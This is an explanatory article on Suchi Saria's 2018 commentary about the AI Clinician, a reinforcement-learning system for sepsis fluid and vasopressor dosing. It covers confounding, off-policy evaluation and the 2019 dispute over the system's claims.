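# Suchi Saria's 2018 commentary on reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment

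## The commentary and the system it discussed

*Individualized sepsis treatment using reinforcement learning* is a commentary by Suchi Saria, a machine learning researcher at Johns Hopkins University, published in the November 2018 issue of *Nature Medicine* (volume 24, pages 1641–1642). Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which sequence of actions earns the most reward. According to its abstract, the commentary discusses using reinforcement learning on two large databases of intensive care records to find individualized strategies for correcting low blood pressure in sepsis.

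The commentary discussed the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Matthieu Komorowski, a clinician at Imperial College London, and his colleagues had described the system in the same journal that autumn. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues listed Saria's commentary among the reviews of their work in a reply to critics the following March, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). This account takes Saria's views from her other writings because the text of the commentary was not available.

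Much of Saria's earlier work was on detecting sepsis early. In 2015 her group published a warning score for septic shock that combines many signals from a patient's electronic record. AcademyHealth, a health research organisation, credits that work with first showing that machine learning could make early detection possible. In *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, Schulam and Saria (2017) also built a model that predicts from a patient's history how an illness is likely to progress under different future treatments, for example lung capacity after no drug, one dose of one drug or two doses of another. They distinguished this from reinforcement learning, which looks for the best rule for choosing actions and predicts the effects of those actions only as a by-product, if at all.

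Saria also had a business interest in the field. *Better medicine through machine learning* (Saria, Butte and Sheikh, 31 December 2018), an editorial, disclosed that she was "scientific founder and/or advisory board member" of Bayesian Health, a company developing real-time decision software for hospitals. The company launched publicly in 2021 with $15 million in funding, according to MedCity News' *Johns Hopkins spinoff looking to build better risk prediction tools emerges* (2021). In May 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its sepsis monitor, in a statement published by Health IT Outcomes as *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. The monitor flags patients who may have sepsis but does not set doses, so it complements the AI Clinician more than it competes with it.

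### Why doctors disagree about doses

*A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* cites an estimated 48.9 million sepsis cases and 11 million sepsis deaths worldwide in 2017, about a fifth of all deaths. Sepsis can kill by lowering blood pressure until the organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids, which increase blood volume, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels.

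Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe the traditional routine for treating sepsis. The doctor sets a target for mean arterial pressure, usually 65 mmHg, and gives fluid until it brings no further improvement, normally at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight (about two litres for a 70-kilogram adult). If the patient is still in shock after that, the doctor gives vasopressors. Septic shock is the stage at which fluid alone cannot maintain blood pressure, and more than 40% of patients who reach it die in hospital.

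Most of that routine is open to argument. Excess fluid builds up and raises the risk of organ failure, while too much vasopressor can raise blood pressure enough to cause bleeding or stroke. Komorowski and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that randomised trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that improving a short-term reading such as blood pressure or urine output can lead to worse long-term survival. They cited a feasibility trial whose results leaned towards giving less fluid, and another trial in which giving vasopressors earlier brought shock under control more often. Neither result establishes an effect on survival. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the Imperial group, still described the problem as having no clear optimal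 solution after decades of research and several rounds of international guidelines.

Guidelines are also written for the average case, so the doctor must work out what the individual patient needs now. Anthony Gordon, a professor of critical care and co-author of the AI Clinician study, made this point in IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis*, where he described guidelines as covering "on average, what's a good thing to do".

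### Why a chain of decisions suits reinforcement learning

Doctors revisit these doses every few hours, and each dose changes the condition that the next one has to treat. The outcome that matters comes only once, perhaps weeks later, and does not show which of the many doses helped. Most medical machine learning is supervised, meaning that a program learns from examples that already include the right answer, such as scans labelled by experts. Sepsis doses have no agreed right answer to learn from. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), an earlier attempt at the same problem, gave both the lack of an agreed answer and the delayed outcome as reasons for choosing reinforcement learning.

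In reinforcement learning, a state is a summary of the patient's condition at one moment, and an action is a treatment the doctor could give then. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The reward is a number that scores the result, and the value of a state is the total reward expected from then on under a given policy. Because value includes later rewards, the method can accept a worse immediate result for a better final outcome. Li (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Applications*, shows this with a route-finding puzzle in which a traveller who always moves to the nearest point misses the shortest way to the destination. A doctor makes the same kind of mistake by giving a litre of fluid that raises blood pressure tonight but strains the organs next week.

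Programs that learn games this way improve by trial and error over millions of rounds. Nobody can do that with patients; *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a 2019 critique of the system by Jeter, Josef and colleagues, calls the idea "patently unethical". The AI Clinician therefore learned from observational data, meaning records of treatment that clinicians chose for their own reasons. The team used the records to estimate how patients tend to respond to each treatment, then calculated the best policy from those estimates. News coverage at the time misleadingly described the program as trying out actions at random.

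### How the AI Clinician works

The training records came from MIMIC-III, an open database of more than 60,000 intensive care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. In it, 17,083 adults met the current definition of sepsis. The team built the model on 80% of these patients and used the other 3,417 to choose between versions of it. They then tested it on unfamiliar hospitals using the eICU Research Institute database, or eRI, which covers more than 3.3 million patients in intensive care units across the United States. The eRI records contained over 10,000 different free-text labels for prescriptions of norepinephrine, the most common vasopressor, and many hospitals had not recorded the running rate of their infusion pumps. After leaving out hospitals with unreliable data, the team had about 80,000 patients.

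The team divided each patient's stay into 4-hour blocks and collected 48 variables for each block, including age, vital signs, laboratory results, earlier illnesses and the treatments already given. They then used k-means clustering to sort all the blocks into 750 groups with similar readings, which are the states. A new patient goes into the group with the closest average readings. The number of groups is a compromise. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that more groups make finer distinctions between patients but leave many groups with few examples to learn from.

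The model has 25 possible actions, each combining one of five levels of total fluid given in a block with one of five levels for the highest vasopressor dose. One of these actions is to give neither. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues later built a display for doctors around the model. Their 2023 paper, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, describes the actions as a substantial but incomplete share of what a clinician might do. They don't include antibiotics, for example.

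Next the team counted what happened after each action. For patients in state 517 who received a certain combination, for example, it calculated the share who were in each state four hours later and used those shares as probabilities. The full table has 750 × 750 × 25 entries, or about 14 million. Stays averaged a little over 14 blocks, so the training patients supplied roughly 200,000 steps to fill it. That averages about ten examples for each pairing of state and action, but doctors chose some actions more often than others, so the examples were unevenly distributed. To keep the system from recommending treatments that were rare in the data, the team allowed only actions that clinicians had taken fairly often. Even so, in 237 of the 750 states, the system recommended an action that no more than 5% of clinicians had chosen.

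To check the table, the team simulated 2.5 million patient histories using the doctors' usual treatment choices. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the real data. The table therefore reproduces average mortality under usual care, but this check does not establish that its predictions are accurate for treatments doctors seldom gave.

The table also treats what happens in the next four hours as depending only on the present state and action, so two patients in the same state get the same advice even if one is recovering and the other is getting worse. Habli and colleagues warn that this could lead the system to recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose, contrary to normal practice.

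The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with nothing in between for a better blood pressure or any other interim sign. Leaving aside any discount for delay, a state from which 20% of patients die is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 points, and one from which 15% die is worth 70. The team then used a standard procedure called policy iteration to find the best action in every state. It relies on the value of taking action *a* in state *s*:

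Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum is over every possible next state s′. P is the probability from the table, r is the reward if the stay ends in s′, V is the value of continuing from s′ under the current policy, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, applied to later rewards. The procedure starts with any policy and calculates V for every state. It then switches each state to the action with the highest Q, recalculates V, and repeats these two steps until no switch brings an improvement.

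The learned policy depends on which patients are in the training set. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) reports that the team therefore repeated the whole process 500 times with different splits of the data and kept the policy that scored best on the held-out patients. Scoring a policy that no patient has ever received is also difficult.

### What the team reported

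The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* reports that patients would be on vasopressors 30% of the time under the learned policy, compared with 17% under the clinicians' policy. The extra doses were mostly small. Komorowski and colleagues described the strategy as giving more patients a low dose of vasopressors, including patients who were not in shock, and limiting fluid.

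The result that drew most attention was that mortality in the eRI patients was lowest among those whose doses were close to the ones the system recommended, and rose as the gap widened. Wighton wrote in Imperial's announcement of the study, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time. These figures come from old records, and no patient had been treated on the system's advice. Patients who are easy to treat may both get the recommended doses and survive, so the matching doses need not be why they survived. The measure of agreement was also loose, because it averaged the gap over a whole stay. The team acknowledged that a patient who got a litre more than recommended and later a litre less would count as a perfect match.

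Komorowski and colleagues called the system a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They planned a first hospital test in which doctors would not see its advice.

There is still a serious case for the approach. It aims to improve 90-day survival, which is what patients care about, while much bedside practice aims to improve the next blood pressure reading. The team argued that doctors often balance short-term and long-term goals badly, and that experienced clinicians have to remind junior ones that good numbers may not mean good treatment. The approach also evaluates the whole course of treatment, so its assessment of an early dose takes into account what happens later.

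The system fits its advice to one of 750 types of patient. This is a closer fit than a guideline can offer, but "individualized" could suggest something closer still. Gordon said in Imperial's announcement that the system had learned from 100,000 patients and, unlike a doctor, remembered them all equally. That figure includes the eRI patients, who were used only to test it. It learned from about 13,700 Boston patients, somewhat fewer than the roughly 15,000 that his co-author Aldo Faisal estimates an intensive care doctor sees in a career.

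The team also proposed to use records that hospitals already keep. Doctors disagree about how to treat sepsis, so for years they have given different treatments to patients with similar records, and the team wanted to learn from those differences what works. This is far cheaper and faster than a long series of randomised trials, since each trial can compare only a few strategies and the grid of states and doses contains 18,750 pairings. However, the approach depends on the patients with similar records having actually been similar.

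## Why past treatment records can mislead

Two patients can have the same readings in a hospital database and still differ in ways that a doctor at the bedside would notice. One may look sicker, or have an abscess that surgeons have not yet drained. If doctors treat such patients more aggressively, and those patients are also more likely to die, aggressive treatment will be correlated with death in the records even if it helps. Statisticians call this confounding, a distortion that arises when something affects both the treatment chosen and the outcome.

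As an invented example, suppose a program puts 100 patients in the same state. Half of them are sicker in a way the record doesn't show, and doctors give most of these sicker patients a high dose.

| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients (50) | 20 of 40 die (50%) | 6 of 10 die (60%) |
| Milder patients (50) | 1 of 10 dies (10%) | 8 of 40 die (20%) |
| All patients, as recorded | 21 of 50 die (42%) | 14 of 50 die (28%) |

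The high dose lowers mortality by 10 percentage points in both groups. But the program is given only the bottom row, where mortality is 14 percentage points higher with the high dose. If it scores survival as +100 and death as −100, as the AI Clinician did, it values the high dose at 16 and the low dose at 44, so it picks the low dose. Yet 40 of the 100 patients would die if all of them got the low dose, and 30 if all got the high dose. More records would not help, because mortality among a million such patients would still be 42% with the high dose and 28% with the low dose.

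### What a comparison of records assumes

In a 2017 paper, Schulam and Saria set out when a comparison like the bottom row can be trusted. Let X be what the record contains about a patient, A the treatment given and Y the outcome. Y[a], called a counterfactual, is the outcome the patient would have under treatment a, whether or not they received it. Records provide P(Y | A, X), the chance of an outcome among patients with record X who received treatment A. A doctor choosing a dose needs P(Y[a] | X), the chance of that outcome if every patient with record X received a. In the invented example, P(Y | A, X) for death on the high dose is 42%, while P(Y[a] | X) is 30%.

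Schulam and Saria show that the two are equal under two assumptions. Consistency means that the outcome recorded for a patient who received a is that patient's Y[a]. It can fail when one label covers several different treatments, as a broad dose band may. The other assumption is that there are no unmeasured confounders: among patients with the same X, knowing which treatment the doctor chose gives no further information about Y[a]. The argument then takes two steps:

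P(Y[a] | X) = P(Y[a] | A = a, X) = P(Y | A = a, X)

The first step requires that there are no unmeasured confounders, and the second requires consistency. The first step fails in the invented example because sicker patients make up 80% of those on the high dose but only half of the patients in the state.

Nobody can check these assumptions from the data alone, because each patient receives one treatment and the outcome under the other is always missing. The records would show the same 42% and 28% if all 100 patients were equally ill and the high dose harmed them. Choosing between these explanations requires outside knowledge of how doctors choose the dose.

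The assumption is harder to meet over a course of treatment, because it has to hold at every decision. Schulam and Saria also wanted to use measurements taken at irregular times, so they had to assume that the timing did not depend on hidden information about the patient's future. That second assumption would fail if a nurse took an extra blood sample because a patient looked worse and nobody recorded the reason.

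### Predicting what would happen without treatment

The same problem affects programs that only predict risk. Schulam and Saria discuss a model, reported by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that was meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely go home. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. They died less often because the existing policy sent them straight to intensive care, where they received more aggressive treatment. If doctors had relied on the model, they might have given these patients less care.

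Caruana and colleagues proposed repairing the model. Schulam and Saria saw the problem as more general, because a model trained to predict outcomes under existing care also learns the treatment patterns in that care, and its predictions can fail when those patterns change. Training only on untreated patients does not solve this, because doctors had reasons for leaving those patients untreated. Schulam and Saria proposed predicting the counterfactual directly, meaning how a patient would do if nobody intervened.

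Their model for this, the counterfactual Gaussian process, is the one mentioned earlier that makes predictions under different future treatments. It builds on a standard method for predicting a curve, with a margin of uncertainty, from scattered measurements. It treats a patient's readings as an underlying trend plus the effects of treatments, and its training objective accounts for how doctors chose and timed those treatments.

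Schulam and Saria first tested their model on simulated patients, whose true risk they knew. They compared it with a model of the same form that averaged over whatever treatments came later. Both models had to predict, 12 hours into a 24-hour stay, how a measure of health would develop without further treatment. Schulam and Saria trained the models on data from three different treatment policies and scored the same test patients each time.

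Two of the policies satisfied the assumptions. Switching the training data from one to the other moved the comparison model's risk scores by an average of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the counterfactual model's by 0.001. When the training data came from the third policy, which broke the assumptions, the counterfactual model's scores moved by 0.128. Its ranking of patients by risk changed even more than the comparison model's, although it still separated high-risk from low-risk patients somewhat better. The method therefore corrects for treatment habits that the record can explain, but loses most of its stability when those habits depend on something not recorded.

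The second experiment used real intensive care records from 428 patients with signs of kidney failure. The model predicted creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, under different dialysis schedules. Over 24 hours, its average error on the readings actually taken was 0.39, which was 0.07 lower than for a version that ignored treatment. It also made plausible counterfactual predictions, such as that a patient who improved on daily dialysis would have stopped improving if the dialysis had ended early. Schulam and Saria could not measure the accuracy of those predictions, which they said would require prospective experimental data.

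Saria returned to the danger in the December 2018 editorial, where she and her colleagues warned against "irrational extrapolation", the assumption that a program trained on easily obtained data will act in each patient's best interest. They imagined a model trained on past emergency admissions to predict who will need a hospital bed. Actual admissions depend partly on free beds, insurance and how hospitals are paid. The model might help a hospital plan its resources, but if used for triage, it could lead staff to turn away a patient who needs admission. It could also repeat past biases around race and sex.

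The editorial recommended building models on causal factors, choosing training data carefully and testing each model on several outside datasets. Outside tests can expose treatment habits specific to one hospital, but they are less useful for detecting habits that hospitals share, such as giving more drugs to patients who look worse.

### Hidden differences in sepsis records

Palmer, Klapaukh and colleagues (2019), in *Intelligently learning from data*, pointed out two possible explanations for the AI Clinician's lower fluid doses. Giving less fluid may improve survival, or patients who need less fluid may simply do better.

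Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) examined the problem in a similar system in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*. They used 21,189 intensive care stays from the Boston database used to train the AI Clinician. They argued that when a state includes both sicker and less sick patients, the learned policy tends to undertreat all of them, as in the invented example.

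Liu and colleagues found evidence of this in the states where septic shock was most common. When they grouped patients by ordinary similarity of readings, they found that doctors had given patients in shock much higher vasopressor doses than other patients in the same state. The doctors were evidently responding to a difference that the states did not capture. Liu and colleagues then gave more weight to the combinations of readings that best tracked treatment, diagnosis and death. The new states were more uniform and the gap in doses shrank, but some patients with and without shock were still grouped together.

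One of their results suggests that the bias also remained. They estimated the value of a policy that gives every patient no vasopressor and at most 100 millilitres of fluid every four hours. Even with the improved states, this estimate did not differ significantly from the estimated value of the doctors' actual treatment. Many of these patients were not in shock and may have needed little treatment, but it is hard to believe that the whole group would have done as well with almost none.

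The AI Clinician's advice fits this pattern for fluid but not for vasopressors, which it recommended more often than doctors did. Confounders other than hidden severity can have the opposite effect. For example, doctors often reduce vasopressors when a dying patient moves to comfort care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than prolong life. If the record doesn't show that decision, low doses are associated with death and look worse than they are.

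A program trained to copy doctors may learn to withdraw treatment. Ren and Liao (2026) tested this in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. They changed patients' readings for lactate, a substance in the blood that tends to rise as shock worsens, left the other readings unchanged, and recorded the treatment that two models recommended. At moderate to high lactate, the model trained to imitate doctors cut treatment by about 15%, while a model designed to resist such patterns raised it by about 10%. Yet the imitating model scored better on both standard measures, including how closely it matched doctors' doses.

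Comfort care is a plausible explanation, but Ren and Liao had to infer it because the records didn't label it. Their test also changes only lactate, which rarely changes alone in a real illness, and compares the models with guidelines whose advice on doses is disputed. The test is better evidence that the imitating model behaves oddly than that the other model would save more lives.

### How far richer records and sensitivity analysis help

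Hospitals can partly address these problems by recording more. The AI Clinician already used 48 variables, and each additional reason for treatment that hospitals record removes a hidden confounder. Liu and colleagues show that making better use of existing data also helps. Martin-Loeches and Zhang (2026), in *Precision medicine in sepsis*, suggest recording clinicians' judgement, including whether they think a patient is getting worse. This would capture some of what doctors now act on but don't write down, although copied notes and differences between observers would make these records unreliable. Even with these additions, researchers could not establish from the data that nothing important was missing.

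Sensitivity analysis allows for possible hidden confounding and estimates how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. The analyst assumes a limit on that strength and calculates the range of results consistent with it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the practical rule that a narrow range supports the estimate, while a wide one means the estimate should not be trusted without further data.

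*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) expresses the limit as a number, Γ. Between two patients with the same recorded history, hidden factors can change the odds of getting one treatment over another by at most a factor of Γ, so a value of 1 means no hidden confounding. In the invented example, the odds of getting the high dose are 4 to 1 for sicker patients and 1 to 4 for less sick ones, so Γ is 16.

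Much smaller values of Γ can badly bias estimates of a treatment's effect when decisions are repeated. Namkoong and colleagues give the case of a treatment that has no effect, where a hidden factor determines who survives and influences who is treated. Suppose half the patients survive and Γ is 2, so that at each decision doctors treat about 59% of future survivors and 41% of the others. Among patients treated every time, survivors outnumber those who died by Γ^(T/2) to 1 after T decisions. At 14 decisions, roughly the average for a stay in the AI Clinician's data, the ratio would be 128 to 1.

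The analysis is more informative if hidden factors affect only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues simulated sepsis patients whose unrecorded illnesses influenced whether doctors gave antibiotics on arrival, but not what they did later. They generated the data with Γ set to 5. Their method correctly showed that giving antibiotics at once was better for assumed values of Γ up to 5.6, while a simpler calculation no longer supported that conclusion when Γ reached 1.75.

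Assuming that only one decision is confounded may be reasonable for antibiotics given on arrival, but it fits fluid and vasopressor doses poorly because doctors revise them every few hours at the bedside. Namkoong and colleagues said that handling even two to five confounded decisions would require new methods.

Allowing for confounding can also hide a real benefit. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) used a sepsis simulator in which 20% of patients had diabetes, which was hidden from the learning program. Ignoring the diabetes gave inaccurate estimates. Allowing for it made the method understate the benefit of a better policy, especially for patients without diabetes, because it overestimated the effect of the hidden condition on them.

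Saria's later work includes a sensitivity analysis on real patients. She co-authored *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS) with Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025). The study of 14,453 patients used reinforcement learning to decide when those already on norepinephrine should also start vasopressin, a second vasopressor. In the outside datasets, the learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while only 31% actually received it. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the rule.

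Kalimouttou and colleagues stated that hidden confounding could affect the result. To check for it, they added information about the hospital and intensive care unit. They also looked for effects that should not exist, such as a link between following the rule and dying in an odd-numbered time block. They found none, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal published in May 2025. Finally, they calculated an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the whole result.

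The E-value was 1.46, so a hidden factor could account for the entire benefit if it were associated with both vasopressin use and death by a factor of about 1.46 each. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, concluded that fairly small unobserved differences could influence the result. Hidden severity in the invented example has a much stronger effect, making patients four times as likely to get the high dose and at least three times as likely to die.

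Several things missing from the data could be such a factor. Murray and colleagues list the choice of antibiotics, the results of bacterial cultures and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. The Bottom Line adds heart ultrasound and capillary refill, the time that colour takes to return to pressed skin. A low E-value does not mean that any of these explains the result, and the recorded readings may already reflect some of their influence. But the benefit was also larger than Murray and colleagues expected from randomised trials, which offer only low-certainty evidence that drugs of this type reduce deaths. Better timing or confounding could account for the difference.

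Recent reviews treat the problem as unsolved. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, write that these systems assume no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true", and that most of their recommendations should count as hypotheses. Martin-Loeches and Zhang want randomised comparisons before such systems guide treatment. More cautious algorithms still need those comparisons. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* used a method that avoids overvaluing actions with little supporting data, but acknowledged that this cannot remove confounding.

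Randomisation addresses confounding because the assigned treatment no longer depends on how ill the patient looks. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial that assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when other vasopressors reach a dose equivalent to either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. In OVISS, the learned rule typically started vasopressin at 0.20 and doctors at 0.37. The trial can therefore test whether starting earlier saves lives, but not whether the learned rule picks the right moment for each patient.

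## Scoring a treatment policy that no patient has received

Developers need some evidence that a learned policy is worth trying before they ask a hospital to use it on patients. Usually they have only the records of patients whom doctors treated in other ways. Off-policy evaluation uses data produced under one policy to estimate how well another would do. The claim that the AI Clinician could outperform doctors depends on this method, as do most claims for later systems of the same kind.

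### Reweighting past cases

The AI Clinician team used importance sampling, a form of off-policy evaluation that reweights past cases by how likely the new policy was to act as the clinicians did. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the weight of one patient's history as

w = ∏ₜ [π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doc(aₜ | sₜ)]

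Here sₜ is the patient's state in time block t and aₜ is the treatment the doctors gave. The top of the fraction is the probability that the new policy would give that treatment in that state, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would. The symbol ∏ multiplies these ratios over every block of the stay. Suppose doctors choose a certain dose half the time and the new policy always chooses it. A patient who got that dose has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2 for the block, and three such blocks in a row give a weight of 8. A patient who got a different dose even once has a weight of 0.

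The simplest estimate multiplies each patient's reward by the weight and averages over all patients. A few very large weights can dominate it. When Gottesman and colleagues tried this on sepsis records, the results were wrong by many orders of magnitude, although the true value had to lie between −100 and +100. The AI Clinician team used the weighted version:

V = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Rᵢ is the total reward of patient i. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within the range of rewards that patients had, but introduces some bias when the sample is small. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that this bias could affect their confidence intervals. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, they guarded against picking a policy that scored well by chance by choosing, from 500 candidates, the one whose 95% confidence interval had the highest lower bound.

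The method also needs the doctors' probabilities, which researchers have to estimate because the records show only what doctors did. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* describes a project on ordering blood tests in which a policy that ordered tests at random 1% of the time appeared to yield more information than the doctors, who ordered tests more often. A poor estimate of the doctors' probabilities may have caused this absurd result.

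### How many patients a score rests on

The effective sample size measures how many patients contribute meaningfully to a weighted estimate. Sun and Tang (2025) calculate it as (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, where wᵢ is the weight of patient i. It equals the number of patients when all weights are equal and is close to 1 when one patient has nearly all the weight.

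Long stays quickly reduce the number of usable patients, because a policy that always gives one fixed treatment in each state can be scored only on patients whose treatment matched it at every decision. If doctors had a 70% chance of agreeing with such a policy at each block, independently of the other blocks, only 0.7% of patients would match it through 14 blocks, or about 23 of the 3,417 patients the AI Clinician team held out from training.

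Gottesman and colleagues found much the same in practice. They learned a policy from the Boston database using 750 states and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients, so the score came mostly from short, atypical stays. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state could be scored on only 167 patients. Komorowski and two of his AI Clinician co-authors, Aldo Faisal and Leo Celi, also worked on this study. It tested a different policy from the AI Clinician's, so the figure of 25 is only a rough guide to the size of the problem for that system.

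### Why treating nobody can score best

A larger effective sample does not guarantee a sound estimate. Take 100 invented patients, each facing a single decision, whose severity is fully recorded:

| | Doctors' choice | Deaths | Weight for "treat nobody" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild patients (60) | No drugs | 6 | 1 |
| Severe patients (40) | Drugs | 16 | 0 |

Under the doctors' care, 78 patients survive and 22 die. With a reward of +100 for each survival and −100 for each death, the doctors' average score is 56. The policy "treat nobody" would not have given the 40 severe patients the drugs they received, so the calculation excludes them. Of the remaining 60 patients, 54 survive and 6 die, which gives the policy an average score of 80.

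The true value of treating nobody depends on what would happen to severe patients without drugs. If all of them died, it would be 8, and if all of them survived, it would be 88. The records can't narrow this range because no severe patient went untreated, and more records from the same doctors would not help. The effective sample size is 60, which looks adequate.

This is a lack of overlap between the two policies, and it differs from hidden confounding because here the record contains everything the doctors knew. Gottesman and colleagues saw it with real patients. By one weighted estimate, never giving fluid or vasopressors scored higher than every other policy they tested, including the doctors' own.

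Another of their estimates, a doubly robust one, put the learned policy ahead. This kind of estimate starts from a model's predictions and uses the weighted outcomes to correct them. But the model's predictions were far too high. On their own, they gave the learned policy a value of about 70, when saving every patient would have given only about 50 at the usual length of stay, after discounting for delay. The correction did not fully remove this overestimate.

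### The dispute of 2019

The same oddity appeared in the AI Clinician paper. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that in most of the 500 versions of the model, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They asked how leaving septic patients untreated could be better on average, and noted that nearly two-thirds of the patients had never received a vasopressor, which made doing nothing look successful.

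Komorowski and colleagues answered that the zero-drug estimate discards every patient who received any drug, and so covers only the healthiest. They are right, but this also means the scoring method can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors' treatment, which was the critics' main point.

The team denied that the AI Clinician's own score had the same fault. They argued that if it did, the system would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This doesn't follow, because the recommendations came from policy iteration on the table of probabilities, and the team used importance sampling only afterwards, to score the finished policies and choose among them. A policy can recommend plenty of drugs and still get its score from a small group of atypical patients. The weights would show whether this happened, but the team didn't report an effective sample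 size in its reply.

The critics also made mistakes. They wrote that the weighting favoured decisions that matched the doctors' and turned out well, and that the system could learn to "game the system" by acting differently in difficult cases. But the weight doesn't depend on a patient's outcome, so someone who died after matching treatment counts in full. Policy iteration doesn't use the weights either, so the system couldn't learn to exploit them. The choice among 500 candidates could still have favoured a policy whose few matching patients happened to do well, and difficult cases do count for little if the system disagrees with doctors about them.

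Jeter and colleagues asked for the team's code in October 2018, did not receive it, and rebuilt the method from the published description. They used data from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluid and vasopressors, and divided it into one-hour blocks instead of four-hour ones. Mortality in this group was 40%, which corresponds to a score of about 20. Their best learned policy scored 40, equivalent to 30% mortality. Yet for one patient whose course they plotted, the policy recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

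Komorowski and colleagues objected that the cohort and model were different and that a single patient proves nothing. The patient was also unusual, since the doctors had tolerated a mean pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours. These objections are sound, because the rebuilt model can't show what the AI Clinician would have advised. Restricting the data to patients who received both drugs also leaves out those for whom doctors decided against one. Still, the exercise gives one example of a high score alongside questionable advice, which is a reason to inspect recommendations as well as scores.

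The team defended the system's safety by reporting that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had taken the recommended action. This is some protection against bizarre advice at a single moment, but it gives much less support to a whole course of treatment. If 5% of clinicians agree at each decision, only 1 patient in 400 receives treatment that matches the advice for two blocks, and 1 in 8,000 for three.

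The team also cited its simulation of patients under the doctors' usual treatment, which had closely matched the real mortality. The average stay was close too, at 14.51 blocks against 14.42. But the table reproduces these averages almost automatically, because simulated patients start in similar states and move between them at the recorded rates. A table made from the 100 invented patients above would predict exactly 22 deaths under the doctors' care, even though it would contain no information about severe patients left untreated.

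The two groups also disagreed about the charts that plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual dose. Giving 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended was associated with nearly double the mortality in the Boston data, but with no visible difference in the eRI data. The team attributed this discrepancy to noise in the smaller Boston sample and to real uncertainty about restricting fluid.

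Gottesman and colleagues had already found a more basic problem with charts that plot mortality against the gap between recommended and received doses. They drew these charts for their learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment, and all three showed the lowest mortality where the gap was smallest. For vasopressors, the three charts were indistinguishable. Most recommended doses are tiny on the scale of the chart, so the gap is roughly the dose the patient received, and sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. The AI Clinician's most widely reported result, that patients did best when their doses were close to its advice, is therefore weak evidence that the advice was good.

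Jeter and colleagues had good reason to object to the four-hour blocks. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within one block, leaving a record of normal pressure and a vasopressor dose. A program could learn from this that patients with normal pressure need vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise with the available data.

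### What old records can assess

In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues recommended that researchers using old records always examine the weights and limit policies to treatments that doctors have given in similar cases. They also suggested policies that offer several options, each with a probability, so that more patients match at least one option and the doctor keeps the final choice. Clinicians should check the work at every stage, including whether the states group patients sensibly. That check matters because policies agreed on only about 26% of treatment choices when Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 states several times from different random starts.

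Two months after Saria's commentary, *Nature Medicine* published a shorter comment, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019). In it, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues told readers to ask whether the program had all the information that influenced doctors, how many patients the evaluation really used, and whether the policy would behave as intended on new patients. They concluded that learning from observational data would be most reliable for refining existing practice, and less so for discovering new treatments.

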